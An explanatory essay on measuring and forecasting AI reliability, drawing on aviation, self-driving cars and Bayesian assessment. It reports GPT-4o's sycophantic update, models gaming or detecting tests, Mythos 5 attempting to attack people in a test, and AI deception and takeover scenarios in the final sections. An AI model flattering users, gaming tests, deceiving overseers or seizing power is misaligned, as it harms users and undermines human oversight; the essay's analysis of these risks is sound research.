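A single name can also cover several versions. By May 2025, the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch (Willison, 2025). Google Cloud offers model names that switch automatically to the latest stable version, so a customer's software can start using a different model without a change to its code. A fixed set of model parameters can therefore be in service for much less time than the table suggests.

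### Can heavy use make up for a short life?

A popular AI model gathers exposure far faster than any aircraft. In April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had only one conversation a week, that would be about 71 million conversations a day. Fourth-generation airliners made about 21 million flights in all of 2025. Not everyone used the same model, but even a model with a tenth of this use would have as many conversations in three days as those airliners made flights that year.

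Exposure is useful as evidence only if someone notices the failures. By the rule of three, 3 million conversations without a serious failure would show that the rate is probably below one per million. ChatGPT would reach 3 million in about an hour, but reviewers checking 10,000 a day would need 300 days to check them all, which is most of the time that Claude Opus 4.1 was available.

AI failures may also come in clusters. If a model mishandles one unusual kind of request, it may fail on a whole run of similar requests and on nothing else for a long time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe this with two quantities. The chance of failure on a test is x, and the chance that another failure immediately follows a failure is λ. The probability of passing n tests in a row is then

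(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1).

If the tests are independent, λ equals x and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. A system that fails on one test in 1,000 then has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000 in a row. If λ is 0.9 instead, the chance is 37%, so a clean record over 10,000 tests is weak evidence that the system fails less often than one test in 1,000.

Some harms take a long time to appear, however many people use a model. A chatbot might affect someone's mental health only after months of conversation, and a million people using it for one day would not reveal this. Heavy use therefore works best for finding faults that are common, cause harm quickly and are easy to see.

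### Evidence of safety and knowledge of faults

Suppose a company's model has completed a million checked tasks with one serious failure, in which it deleted a customer's files. Those tasks are statistical evidence about that model's failure rate, but only indirect evidence about a successor with different parameters. The company can still use what it learned about the situation in which the model deleted files to train and test the successor.

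Losing the lessons learned from earlier models makes the next model more dangerous. A developer that kept every lesson could release a much safer model and still be unable to prove it, because losing the evidence from earlier models makes it harder to know how dangerous the next one is.

### The limits of testing

Even when a system never changes, its reliability can be too high to prove by testing. Two 1993 papers made this argument, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and the other by Ricky Butler and George Finelli. The standard example is commercial aviation's target of no more than one accident per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 3 billion accident-free hours, or 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

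Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a limited period of operation should raise engineers' existing confidence. For the aviation target, it added almost nothing, as Strigini recalls in an email that Chambers (2025) reproduces in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Accident statistics now show that most large airliners were very safe, but regulators have to decide before those statistics exist. They cannot rule out that a new type is one of the rare ones, like the 737 MAX, that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

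The targets for cars are less extreme but still demanding. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The research organisation RAND calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, but they used several software versions over those miles.

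These calculations assume that the system stays the same. Chambers, a systems engineer, draws the strictest conclusion, that changing one line of code or one parameter in a neural network invalidates any safety claim based on operating hours. Chambers cites the July 2019 outage at the internet company Cloudflare, when a single faulty firewall rule took down a large part of the web. The case shows that a tiny change can break a reliable system, but not how often that happens. If nearly every change were harmless, discarding all earlier evidence would be wasteful.

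### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives, but assessors can rarely justify such a detailed starting point. The conservative method requires only a few beliefs from them. It considers every set of starting probabilities that fits those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that results.

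Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. They first consider a single version, A. The target p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Before any road testing, assessors have confidence θ that A meets a much more ambitious goal, ε, which is 100 times safer than human drivers. After n miles without a death, the lowest confidence that A meets the target is very nearly

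θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

In the denominator, θe^(−εn) represents the possibility that A only just meets its ambitious goal, and the other term represents the possibility that it only just misses the human target. With θ = 90%, 69 million miles are enough for 95% confidence, a quarter of RAND's figure. This saving comes entirely from what the assessors believed beforehand, so with θ = 10%, A needs 476 million miles.

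The company now replaces A with version B, and assessors have confidence φ that B is no worse than A. In the least favourable case, the probability is divided among three possibilities:

| Possibility | Probability before testing | Chance of the observed safe miles |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions just meet the ambitious goal | φ + θ − 1 | e^(−ε(n_A + n_B)) |
| Both versions just miss the human target | 1 − θ | e^(−p(n_A + n_B)) |
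| A is almost perfect, but B just misses the human target | 1 − φ | e^(−p·n_B) |

Here n_A and n_B are the miles each version has driven without a death. Multiplying the two entries in each row gives three products, and the lowest confidence in B is the top row's product divided by the sum of all three.

A's safe miles are no evidence against the bottom row, because an almost perfect A would have produced the same record. Only B's own miles can make that case less likely. The next table shows the results when A has driven 69 million safe miles and θ is 90%. The middle column comes from the formula.

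| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Lowest confidence in B before it drives | Safe miles B needs for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0 |
| 99% | 94% | 19 million |
| 80% | 74% | About 170 million |

At 80%, B needs about two and a half times as many miles as A did, even though the assessors think B is probably at least as safe. Without some direct belief about B, ignoring A and testing B from scratch would not take fewer miles. The assessors began testing A with a direct 90% belief that it met the ambitious goal, but their only belief about B concerns how it compares with A.

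More evidence about A can even increase the testing that B needs. As A's spotless record grows, it becomes more likely that A is almost perfect, which gives more weight to the possibility that B is worse. If φ is 80%, B's required mileage falls at first as A drives further, but eventually rises without limit.

The same arithmetic works for AI tasks, because only the product of the failure rate and the amount of use matters. Suppose the target is one serious failure per million tasks and the other assumptions stay the same. The old model would need about 750,000 checked tasks without a failure. Its replacement would need another 210,000 if φ is 99%, or 1.9 million if φ is 80%. At 10,000 checks a day, 1.9 million tasks would take about six months. OpenAI normally gives customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but Anthropic promises only 60 days.

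These figures are worst cases, not best estimates, and B may well be safe long before anyone can demonstrate it. They are also conservative only for the claim the assessor is testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the most pessimistic starting beliefs for one claim, such as a limit on the failure rate, may not be the most pessimistic for another, such as a year without failures.

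### When only the operating conditions change

A more recent calculation, in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), gives old evidence some value without requiring certainty. Its example is a self-driving car that has operated safely in a city during autumn and winter and now has to operate there in spring and summer. The calculation counts driving scenarios instead of miles, and the target is a failure rate below one per 1,000 scenarios.

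In their example, rain, poor visibility or other adverse conditions affect 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. They treat this difference as grounds for 90% confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. They also assume 80% confidence that the car fails on fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios in each season, which gives some direct support for its safety in summer.

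With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the lowest confidence that the car meets its summer target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. Those 1,000 old winter scenarios replace about 120 new summer ones, so each counts for roughly an eighth of a summer scenario. Further winter driving adds less and less because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

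This result can't be used to calculate how much operating experience carries over from one AI model to the next. The car and its software stayed the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. They could also support their 90% figure by comparing how often bad conditions occur. The corresponding figure for a newly trained model would have to be based mostly on test results, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

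### An update as a repair

The opposing view is that each new version is a repair to one continuing system. Reliability engineers treat many products this way, including the machines Duane studied to derive his learning curves. On this view, operating experience improves AI through frequent updates, and a developer that kept a faulty model in service for 20 years would learn much less.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied this approach to 51 months of Waymo disengagements, even though Waymo updated its software throughout. They fitted several reliability growth models and corrected the forecasts using each model's past errors. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests, but not as proof of safety. They also warn that a redesign after a fatal crash could make the earlier fatality data obsolete.

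Failure rates fall under repeated updates only if the repairs work and do not add too many new faults. Salako and Zhao state the condition in its strict form, with no new faults at all. A less strict version shows what happens otherwise. Suppose that each update removes a share f of the current failure rate but adds new faults with a combined rate of g:

new rate = (1 − f) × old rate + g.

The failure rate settles at g/f. If each update removes 30% of failures (f) and adds 1 failure per million tasks (g), a system that starts at 10 per million goes to 8, then 6.6, then 5.6, and levels off at 3.3. Updating twice as often reaches that level sooner but does not lower it. A system already below 3.3 gets worse with each update.

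Fixes to AI models may also be less durable than fixes made by redesigning an aircraft part. Retraining a neural network can change many parameters at once, so correcting one behaviour can disturb another. A model trained from scratch inherits none of the old model's parameters, so the developer has to make each correction again.

Pan and colleagues support both sides of this argument. They count retraining as repair, but warn that evidence becomes outdated when the model, its tools or its sources of information change. An update can damage earlier abilities, and a higher test score may mean only that the system has learned to exploit the test. They recommend that developers give each update its own version label, have it tested independently, and compare the failure rates before and after it.

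There is some evidence of such setbacks. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment with an image classifier whose accuracy could fall and then recover as researchers retrained it to resist deliberately altered images. Mythos 5's unusual aggressiveness in tests is another example. These cases show that newer models can be worse in some respects, but not how often this happens. Nobody can calculate the floor without knowing the rate of new faults per update.

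### The GPT-4o update and rollback

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 is a well-documented example of a repair that added a fault. The company meant to improve the model's default personality but made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes it endorsing harmful ideas.

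OpenAI attributed the problem to its use of feedback. It trains models partly on signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and for this update it gave too much weight to short-term reactions. People may like a flattering answer at the time even if it harms them later. Operating experience was therefore part of the cause, because the company drew the wrong lesson from it and did not catch the fault before launch.

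OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April, three days after the release. The ability to roll back is an advantage over aircraft. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing corrected it, whereas OpenAI could return to a model that people had already used extensively, and that model's operating record became relevant again. A company can recover this quickly only while it keeps the previous model ready to run.

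Heavy use probably helped reveal the fault quickly, but it also exposed many people to the fault before OpenAI withdrew the update. At one conversation per weekly user, ChatGPT would have handled more than 200 million conversations in those three days, although the update may not have reached everyone. A fault that affected one conversation in a million would have been much harder to notice and could have stayed in service for months.

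The episode is a reason not to assume that each update is an improvement, but the lesson outlasted the faulty version. OpenAI said it would change its training methods and its standing instructions to the model to discourage sycophancy. It also published a detailed account, which Willison compares to a good report on a computer outage, and other developers could learn from that account too.

### What carries over between models

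| Form of experience | Does it carry over? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Test suites | Usually | They cover only failures that someone thought to test |
| Incident records | Yes | They must identify the version and the type of failure |
| Training data | Usually | The new model may learn something different from the same data |
| Monitoring | Usually | Alarms designed for old faults may miss new ones |
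| Staff | Usually | Some of their knowledge concerns only the old model |
| Learned behaviour | Not reliably | Retraining can change it |
| Users' knowledge of a model's faults | Partly | The new model may fail on different tasks |

Test suites are probably the most direct way to preserve a lesson. After a failure, the developer can write a test that recreates the situation and run that test on every later model. OpenAI similarly advises customers to send representative requests to both the old and new models before switching.

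But the tools for testing change too. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move their tests to another product. Anthropic's October 2026 interface no longer accepts the settings that control how much a model's answers vary at random, so a customer who used them to make tests repeatable cannot test the new version under the same conditions.

Incident records also need enough detail to distinguish kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examined records of a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. It found that records that did not distinguish the two could lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors tried to use them cautiously. A log that shows only that a model failed,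 and not how, may therefore be of little use for judging the next model.

What staff learn from failures should outlast most models if AI developers forget as slowly as rocket organisations appear to. The greater danger is that staff will correctly remember the old model's weaknesses and look for them in a new model that has different ones.

Users lose more than developers do. Someone who has worked with a model for a year may know which tasks it reliably completes and which answers need checking. That knowledge is a safeguard, but it may be wrong for the replacement. Some customers also fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples). OpenAI shuts down the fine-tuned versions along with the original model. A customer who kept the examples can reuse them, but has to repeat the training and testing.

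Old models are also useful to researchers. Anthropic lists losing access to them for comparative studies among the disadvantages of retirement, along with risks to safety and to the models' welfare. It retires models anyway because it needs the computing capacity for new ones.

### Do investigations finish before a model is replaced?

OpenAI published its detailed account of the GPT-4o update a week after the release. It could work that quickly because the fault was widespread, the company already had the relevant data, and its own recent change had caused the fault.

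Investigations by independent bodies take much longer. The NTSB took about a year to adopt its final report on the collision over the Potomac, and investigators had not published one on Air India Flight 171 after nearly 18 months. A year-long investigation that began when an AI model was released would end at about the time Anthropic retires a typical model. But failures happen after release, and people may not report them at once. If the investigation began after 170 days, the mean delay in the AI Incident Database's self-driving reports, it would end about 18 months after the incident. Seven of the 12 models in the table of service lives did not last that long, even counting from their start dates.

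The findings could still be useful, because the same company often builds later models using similar training methods. But the findings would arrive after several successors had entered service. Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test in July 2026, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Investigators had about four months to find causes the company could correct in that release.

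Investigators also need the model itself to repeat a failure under controlled conditions. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) of its retired models, and hopes to make past models available to the public again eventually. Until then, outside investigators will generally need the company's help to run a model after it is retired.

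## How quickly might AI failure rates fall?

If AI fails on 2.5% of one-hour tasks today, reaching one failure in a million would take about 110 years if its failure rate fell as fast as the airliner accident rate has. It would take just under four and a half years if time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, kept growing at their current rate and the chance of failing per minute stayed constant throughout a task. Forecasts based on accumulated use range from 7 to 49 years, but the same kind of forecast for self-driving cars already looks too pessimistic about Waymo. Total harm could rise even as the failure rate falls, and failure rates on ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe.

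### Three forecasts from one starting point

The 2.5% is the failure rate that a constant hazard implies for a model with a 27-hour time horizon. At that rate, someone who did 2,000 one-hour tasks a year would fail at 50 of them. At one in a million, they would fail once in 500 years. The number of halvings between the two rates is

log₂(0.025 / 0.000001) = log₂(25,000) ≈ 14.6.

Fatal airliner accidents per flight have halved about every 7.5 years. If AI failure rates fell at the same pace, the 14.6 halvings needed would take about 110 years. But the airliner record starts at 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights, already close to one in a million, so it gives no evidence about how long the fall from a few per cent takes. The Ariane 5 rocket's failure rate did fall through that range, halving about every three years. At that pace, AI would need 44 years.

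The time-horizon forecast also uses 14.6 halvings of the failure rate. With a constant hazard, the failure rate halves each time the horizon doubles. The horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, so 14.6 halvings would take 53 months. By then the horizon would be about 690,000 hours, or roughly 350 years of full-time work, and nobody could time a person on a task that long.

This result depends on how fast horizons double and on whether the hazard stays constant during a task. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months, the forecast would be eight and a half years. If the hazard instead declines during a task, as METR's data suggest, a 27-hour horizon implies a starting failure rate of 9%, and each halving takes six months. Reaching one in a million then takes just over eight years. Both forecasts also assume that a trend measured mostly on software tasks with checkable answers continues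 far beyond the data.

The third forecast uses a power law in exposure. To cut the failure rate by a factor of 25,000, accumulated use must multiply by 25,000^(1/a). With a = 0.4, that is about 100 billion. The time this takes depends on the exponent and on how fast accumulated use grows:

| Exponent a | Use doubles each year | Use quadruples each year | Use grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
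| 0.3 | 49 years | 24 years | 15 years |
| 0.4 | 37 years | 18 years | 11 years |
| 0.6 | 24 years | 12 years | 7 years |

Such growth could not last long enough to bring the failure rate down to one in a million, which would require 100 billion times as much accumulated use. If AI has done a billion one-hour tasks so far, that would equal about six million years of work by everyone alive. If accumulated use instead doubles each year for a decade and annual use then stays constant, an exponent of 0.4 reduces the failure rate from 2.5% to 0.16% in the first ten years and only to 0.08% in the next ten. Under this model, developers could not reach one in a million through ordinary use alone, so they would have to find rare failures some other way, for example with tests designed to provoke them.

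None of the three forecasts includes a minimum failure rate. If one task in 10,000 has instructions too ambiguous for any model to get right reliably, the failure rate stops falling after eight halvings, no matter how quickly they happen.

### A forecast for self-driving cars

Perrone, the founder of a company that makes self-driving systems, applied reliability growth to cars at the end of 2024. The formula for the test miles needed is

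miles = (starting failure rate × deaths per fatal failure / target death rate)^(1/β),

where β is the power-law exponent. The examples that need 4 trillion miles or far more start from one failure per 100 miles, with two deaths in each fatal failure and a target of one death per 100 million miles.

The main forecast for robotaxis, which is milder, starts from one failure per 10,000 miles and uses an exponent of 0.4, which gives 57 billion miles of testing. Perrone reduces this by 10% because robotaxis drive in a narrower range of conditions than private cars. At a billion real and simulated miles a year, testing would take 51 years. Perrone adds nine months for a final test without failures and five years for production and approval, which puts broad commercial use in 2081. Paid service with little or no remote help is forecast for 2051.

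Waymo now adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, driving 57 billion miles would take about 280 years, and driving 4 trillion would take about 20,000 years. Yet after 271 million miles, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 95% fewer serious crashes according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

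Perrone's formula can be checked against that record. With the robotaxi settings, it predicts 8.5 deaths per 100 million miles once the cars have driven 271 million miles. The predicted rate is higher earlier, so the formula implies at least 23 deaths in total. Waymo's data include three crashes that caused serious injury or death. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the formula greatly overestimated these cars' death rate.

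Part of the error may come from differences in what counts as experience. Perrone includes simulated miles, whereas Waymo's driverless total excludes both simulated miles and miles driven with a human safety driver. The forecast is also highly sensitive to the exponent. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the required experience from 57 billion miles to 400 million, which Waymo would reach in early 2027.

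The predicted dates have not yet been proven wrong. Perrone's 2081 date is for robotaxis that can work almost anywhere, and Waymo still chooses its cities. Waymo's mileage also would not satisfy Perrone's final test, which requires 844 million miles without a failure to show that a car is twice as safe as human drivers. At its current pace, Waymo would need more than four years to drive that far, with no change to the software.

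### Karpathy's "march of nines"

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described a different pattern in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, claiming that each additional "nine" of reliability takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. The Tesla team gained two or three nines in his roughly five years there.

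This explains why an impressive demonstration can come long before a usable product. In about 2014, Karpathy had a faultless ride in a self-driving car from the Waymo project and thought the technology was nearly ready. Where failures are serious, most of the work comes after the system works 90% of the time. Karpathy argues that this is also true of production software, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

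Cutting a 2.5% failure rate to one in a million takes 4.4 more nines. At Tesla's pace, that would take 7 to 11 years, which is close to the time-horizon forecast with a declining hazard. The agreement is weak evidence, since Karpathy was unsure how many nines Tesla had gained and did not say how the team measured them.

The claim that each nine takes equal work is much more optimistic than a power law. With an exponent of 0.4, each nine requires about 316 times as much accumulated use as the one before. Both can be true only if engineers find ways to learn more from each mile, or to learn without driving. The time per nine can also change even if the work stays the same. At two years per nine, 4.4 nines take almost nine years, but if AI tools doubled the pace of the work every year, they would take just over three.

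### Why the rate might fall quickly

Unlike airlines, AI developers have many failures to learn from and no decades-old products to modify. If people use a model for 10 million tasks a day, a failure that affects one task in a million happens ten times a day. Airlines worldwide had four fatal accidents in 2025. If someone notices the failures, a developer could collect more examples of a rare fault in a week than aviation investigators see in years.

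AI developers can also deploy corrections faster. US airlines had more than nine years after the Cali crash to fit better terrain warning systems, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can change every copy at once. Karpathy, though sceptical of short timelines, agrees with Patel that digital things are "a million times easier" to change than physical ones. Patel adds that today's models already have some of the perception and common sense that self-driving engineers spent years building. Karpathy only partly accepts this, because the models still make many mistakes.

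The speed of learning depends heavily on how much harm a failure can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare two cases. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed the best humans at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. That process took over two decades because each round put people at risk. Much software work is closer to chess, since an agent can attempt a task thousands of times in a closed environment and a computer can check the result.

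AI can also look for faults itself. Security engineers have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers found faults on a scale no human could match and became a core part of defence, even though attackers could use them for free. Defenders had the advantage of better access to the systems they were testing. Google has since added language models to its fuzzers. If AI can search for its own rare failures in the same way, developers will not have to wait for users to run into them.

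### Why it might fall slowly

The forecasts assume a fixed task, but people will give AI different tasks as it improves. Under a constant hazard, the failure rate per task stays the same if users double the length of the tasks they hand over each time the horizon doubles. Users may also give AI work that its tests didn't cover. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool from the software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases.

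Learning may also have to start again in each field. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and hospitals or banks may be unwilling or legally unable to share records of failures with an AI developer. The developer can correct every copy of a model in a day, but only if it knows about the fault.

Giving AI systems more autonomy removes the people who catch their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if a person must approve every action, the approval will become a formality or a less careful competitor will win the business. They favour audits, automatic cut-offs and limits on what an agent can access. These measures can stop many failures from doing damage, but someone has to set them up for each new use.

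A failure rate measured in ordinary use does not predict how often a model will fail under attack. A model that reveals confidential data in response to only one request in a billion would have an excellent record in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds that request can send it every time. Airbus and Boeing leave sabotage out of their accident statistics, so the airliner curves contain no evidence about how quickly an industry learns to resist deliberate attack. AI tools that help developers find faults also help attackers, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their later essay that an attacker does not need to wait for slow-moving organisations to adopt a technology. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk because many have weak defences.

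Shared faults are dangerous even without an attacker. Suppose a million copies of an agent each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about one fails per day, and the chance that more than ten fail on the same day is about 1 in 100 million. If they all share one fault and fail together, the average failure rate is the same, but all million fail at once every 2,700 years on average, with no failures in between. The accident record would almost certainly contain no failures before the first such day, and a change in the world, such as an unusual date or a widely used website changing its format, could bring that day forward.

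### How harm can grow while the rate falls

Total harm is the amount of use multiplied by the accident rate and by the average harm per accident. In this example the accident rate halves every year:

| | Tasks a year | Accidents per million tasks | Accidents | Cost per accident | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 billion | 10 | 10,000 | $1,000 | $10 million |
| In three years, if use triples each year | 27 billion | 1.25 | 33,750 | $1,000 | $34 million |
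| In three years, if use and cost per accident both double each year | 8 billion | 1.25 | 10,000 | $8,000 | $80 million |

In the last row the number of accidents hasn't changed at all. The harm grows because people have given the AI more important work.

If the accident rate follows a power law, a rise in the number of accidents is hard to prevent while use is growing. If annual use doubles each year and the exponent is 0.4, the accident rate falls by 24% a year but the number of accidents rises by 52%. For any exponent below 1, steady exponential growth in use outweighs the improvement it brings. The annual number of accidents falls only after growth slows, or if developers improve the system in ways that do not depend on use.

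Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's collisions in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. But from 2023 to 2026, the company's collision rate fell from 57 to under 6 per million miles. Its injury-crash rate did not fall nearly as much, so the drop must be mainly in minor collisions or in how companies report them. Just over 80% of the county's collisions in 2026 caused no apparent injury.

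Waymo's cars replace human drivers, so total crashes may not rise even if Waymo's do. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports the company's estimate that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same 271 million miles. The comparison is harder for AI agents that do work nobody did before, because all the harm they cause is additional.

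Patel observes that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years. A coding agent with the same error rate per unit of work would make its first mistake much sooner, because it works much faster than a person.

### Can people learn from a catastrophe?

Accident rates in aviation, mining and road transport fell because people survived the failures and studied them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that superhuman AI would offer no such chance. If an AI became able to overpower humanity and did so, nobody would be left to study the failure. In the debate over Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), one commenter compares the problem to the Viking spacecraft, which controllers could not recover after losing their only means of sending it corrections.

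In Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the "first critical try" comes when AI systems could disempower all humans if they chose to. From then on, safety depends on what the systems choose rather than on what they can do. Carlsmith thinks people might prevent any single system from gaining that much power, but that it would be harder to prevent a group of systems from having it together, because people will probably rely on some AI systems to guard against others. The group might not need to cooperate, since a war or other crisis could give many systems the same reason to seize power at about the same time.

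Developers can still learn from smaller failures. Carlsmith notes that they might catch an AI attempting a takeover and study it, and that engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt after practising in less dangerous conditions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes the AI researcher Sam Marks, who expects that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that nobody disputes this, and that the question is whether the lessons will be enough. A model that cannot take over may behave well for that reason alone, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a model that could take over would behave.

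The most serious objection to using accident curves for AI is that a falling rate of deleted files or wrong refunds reduces the risk of catastrophe only if the two share causes. Even a falling risk can add up to a lot over time. If the chance of an irreversible catastrophe were 1% this year and halved every five years, the total chance over all future years would be about 7.5%. If it halved every year, the total would be about 2%. These numbers are invented, and the real ones can't be estimated from any accident record.

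Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread into critical work over decades, as electricity did, rather than in a single decisive moment, because organisations will first demand evidence that it is reliable in less important uses. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with something important. On this view, dangerous faults show up while they are still small, and regulators, competitors and other safeguards limit the damage from those that remain. Self-driving cars fit the argument fairly well, since Cruise and Uber, which took more risks than Waymo, both left the business.

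Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem that testing and monitoring can address. They consider catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero, but they accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss. This is one reason they want to avoid such concentration. They also acknowledge that regulation would be harder if companies adopted AI in important work faster than regulators could respond.

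The disagreement is therefore partly about checkable facts. According to a Lawfare review, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares leaves three questions unsettled: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Gradual diffusion bears mainly on the last question. It gives people time to find faults, but the sepsis tool reached hospitals with a serious fault, and a model that recognises tests could pass through each stage without revealing how it would behave with more power.

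Slow diffusion would also slow the forecast fall in failure rates. If accumulated use in critical work grew by only 10% a year, a power law with an exponent of 0.4 would halve the failure rate about every 18 years. The caution that keeps early failures small would also leave developers with less experience to learn from, unless they could get that experience from tests and less dangerous uses.
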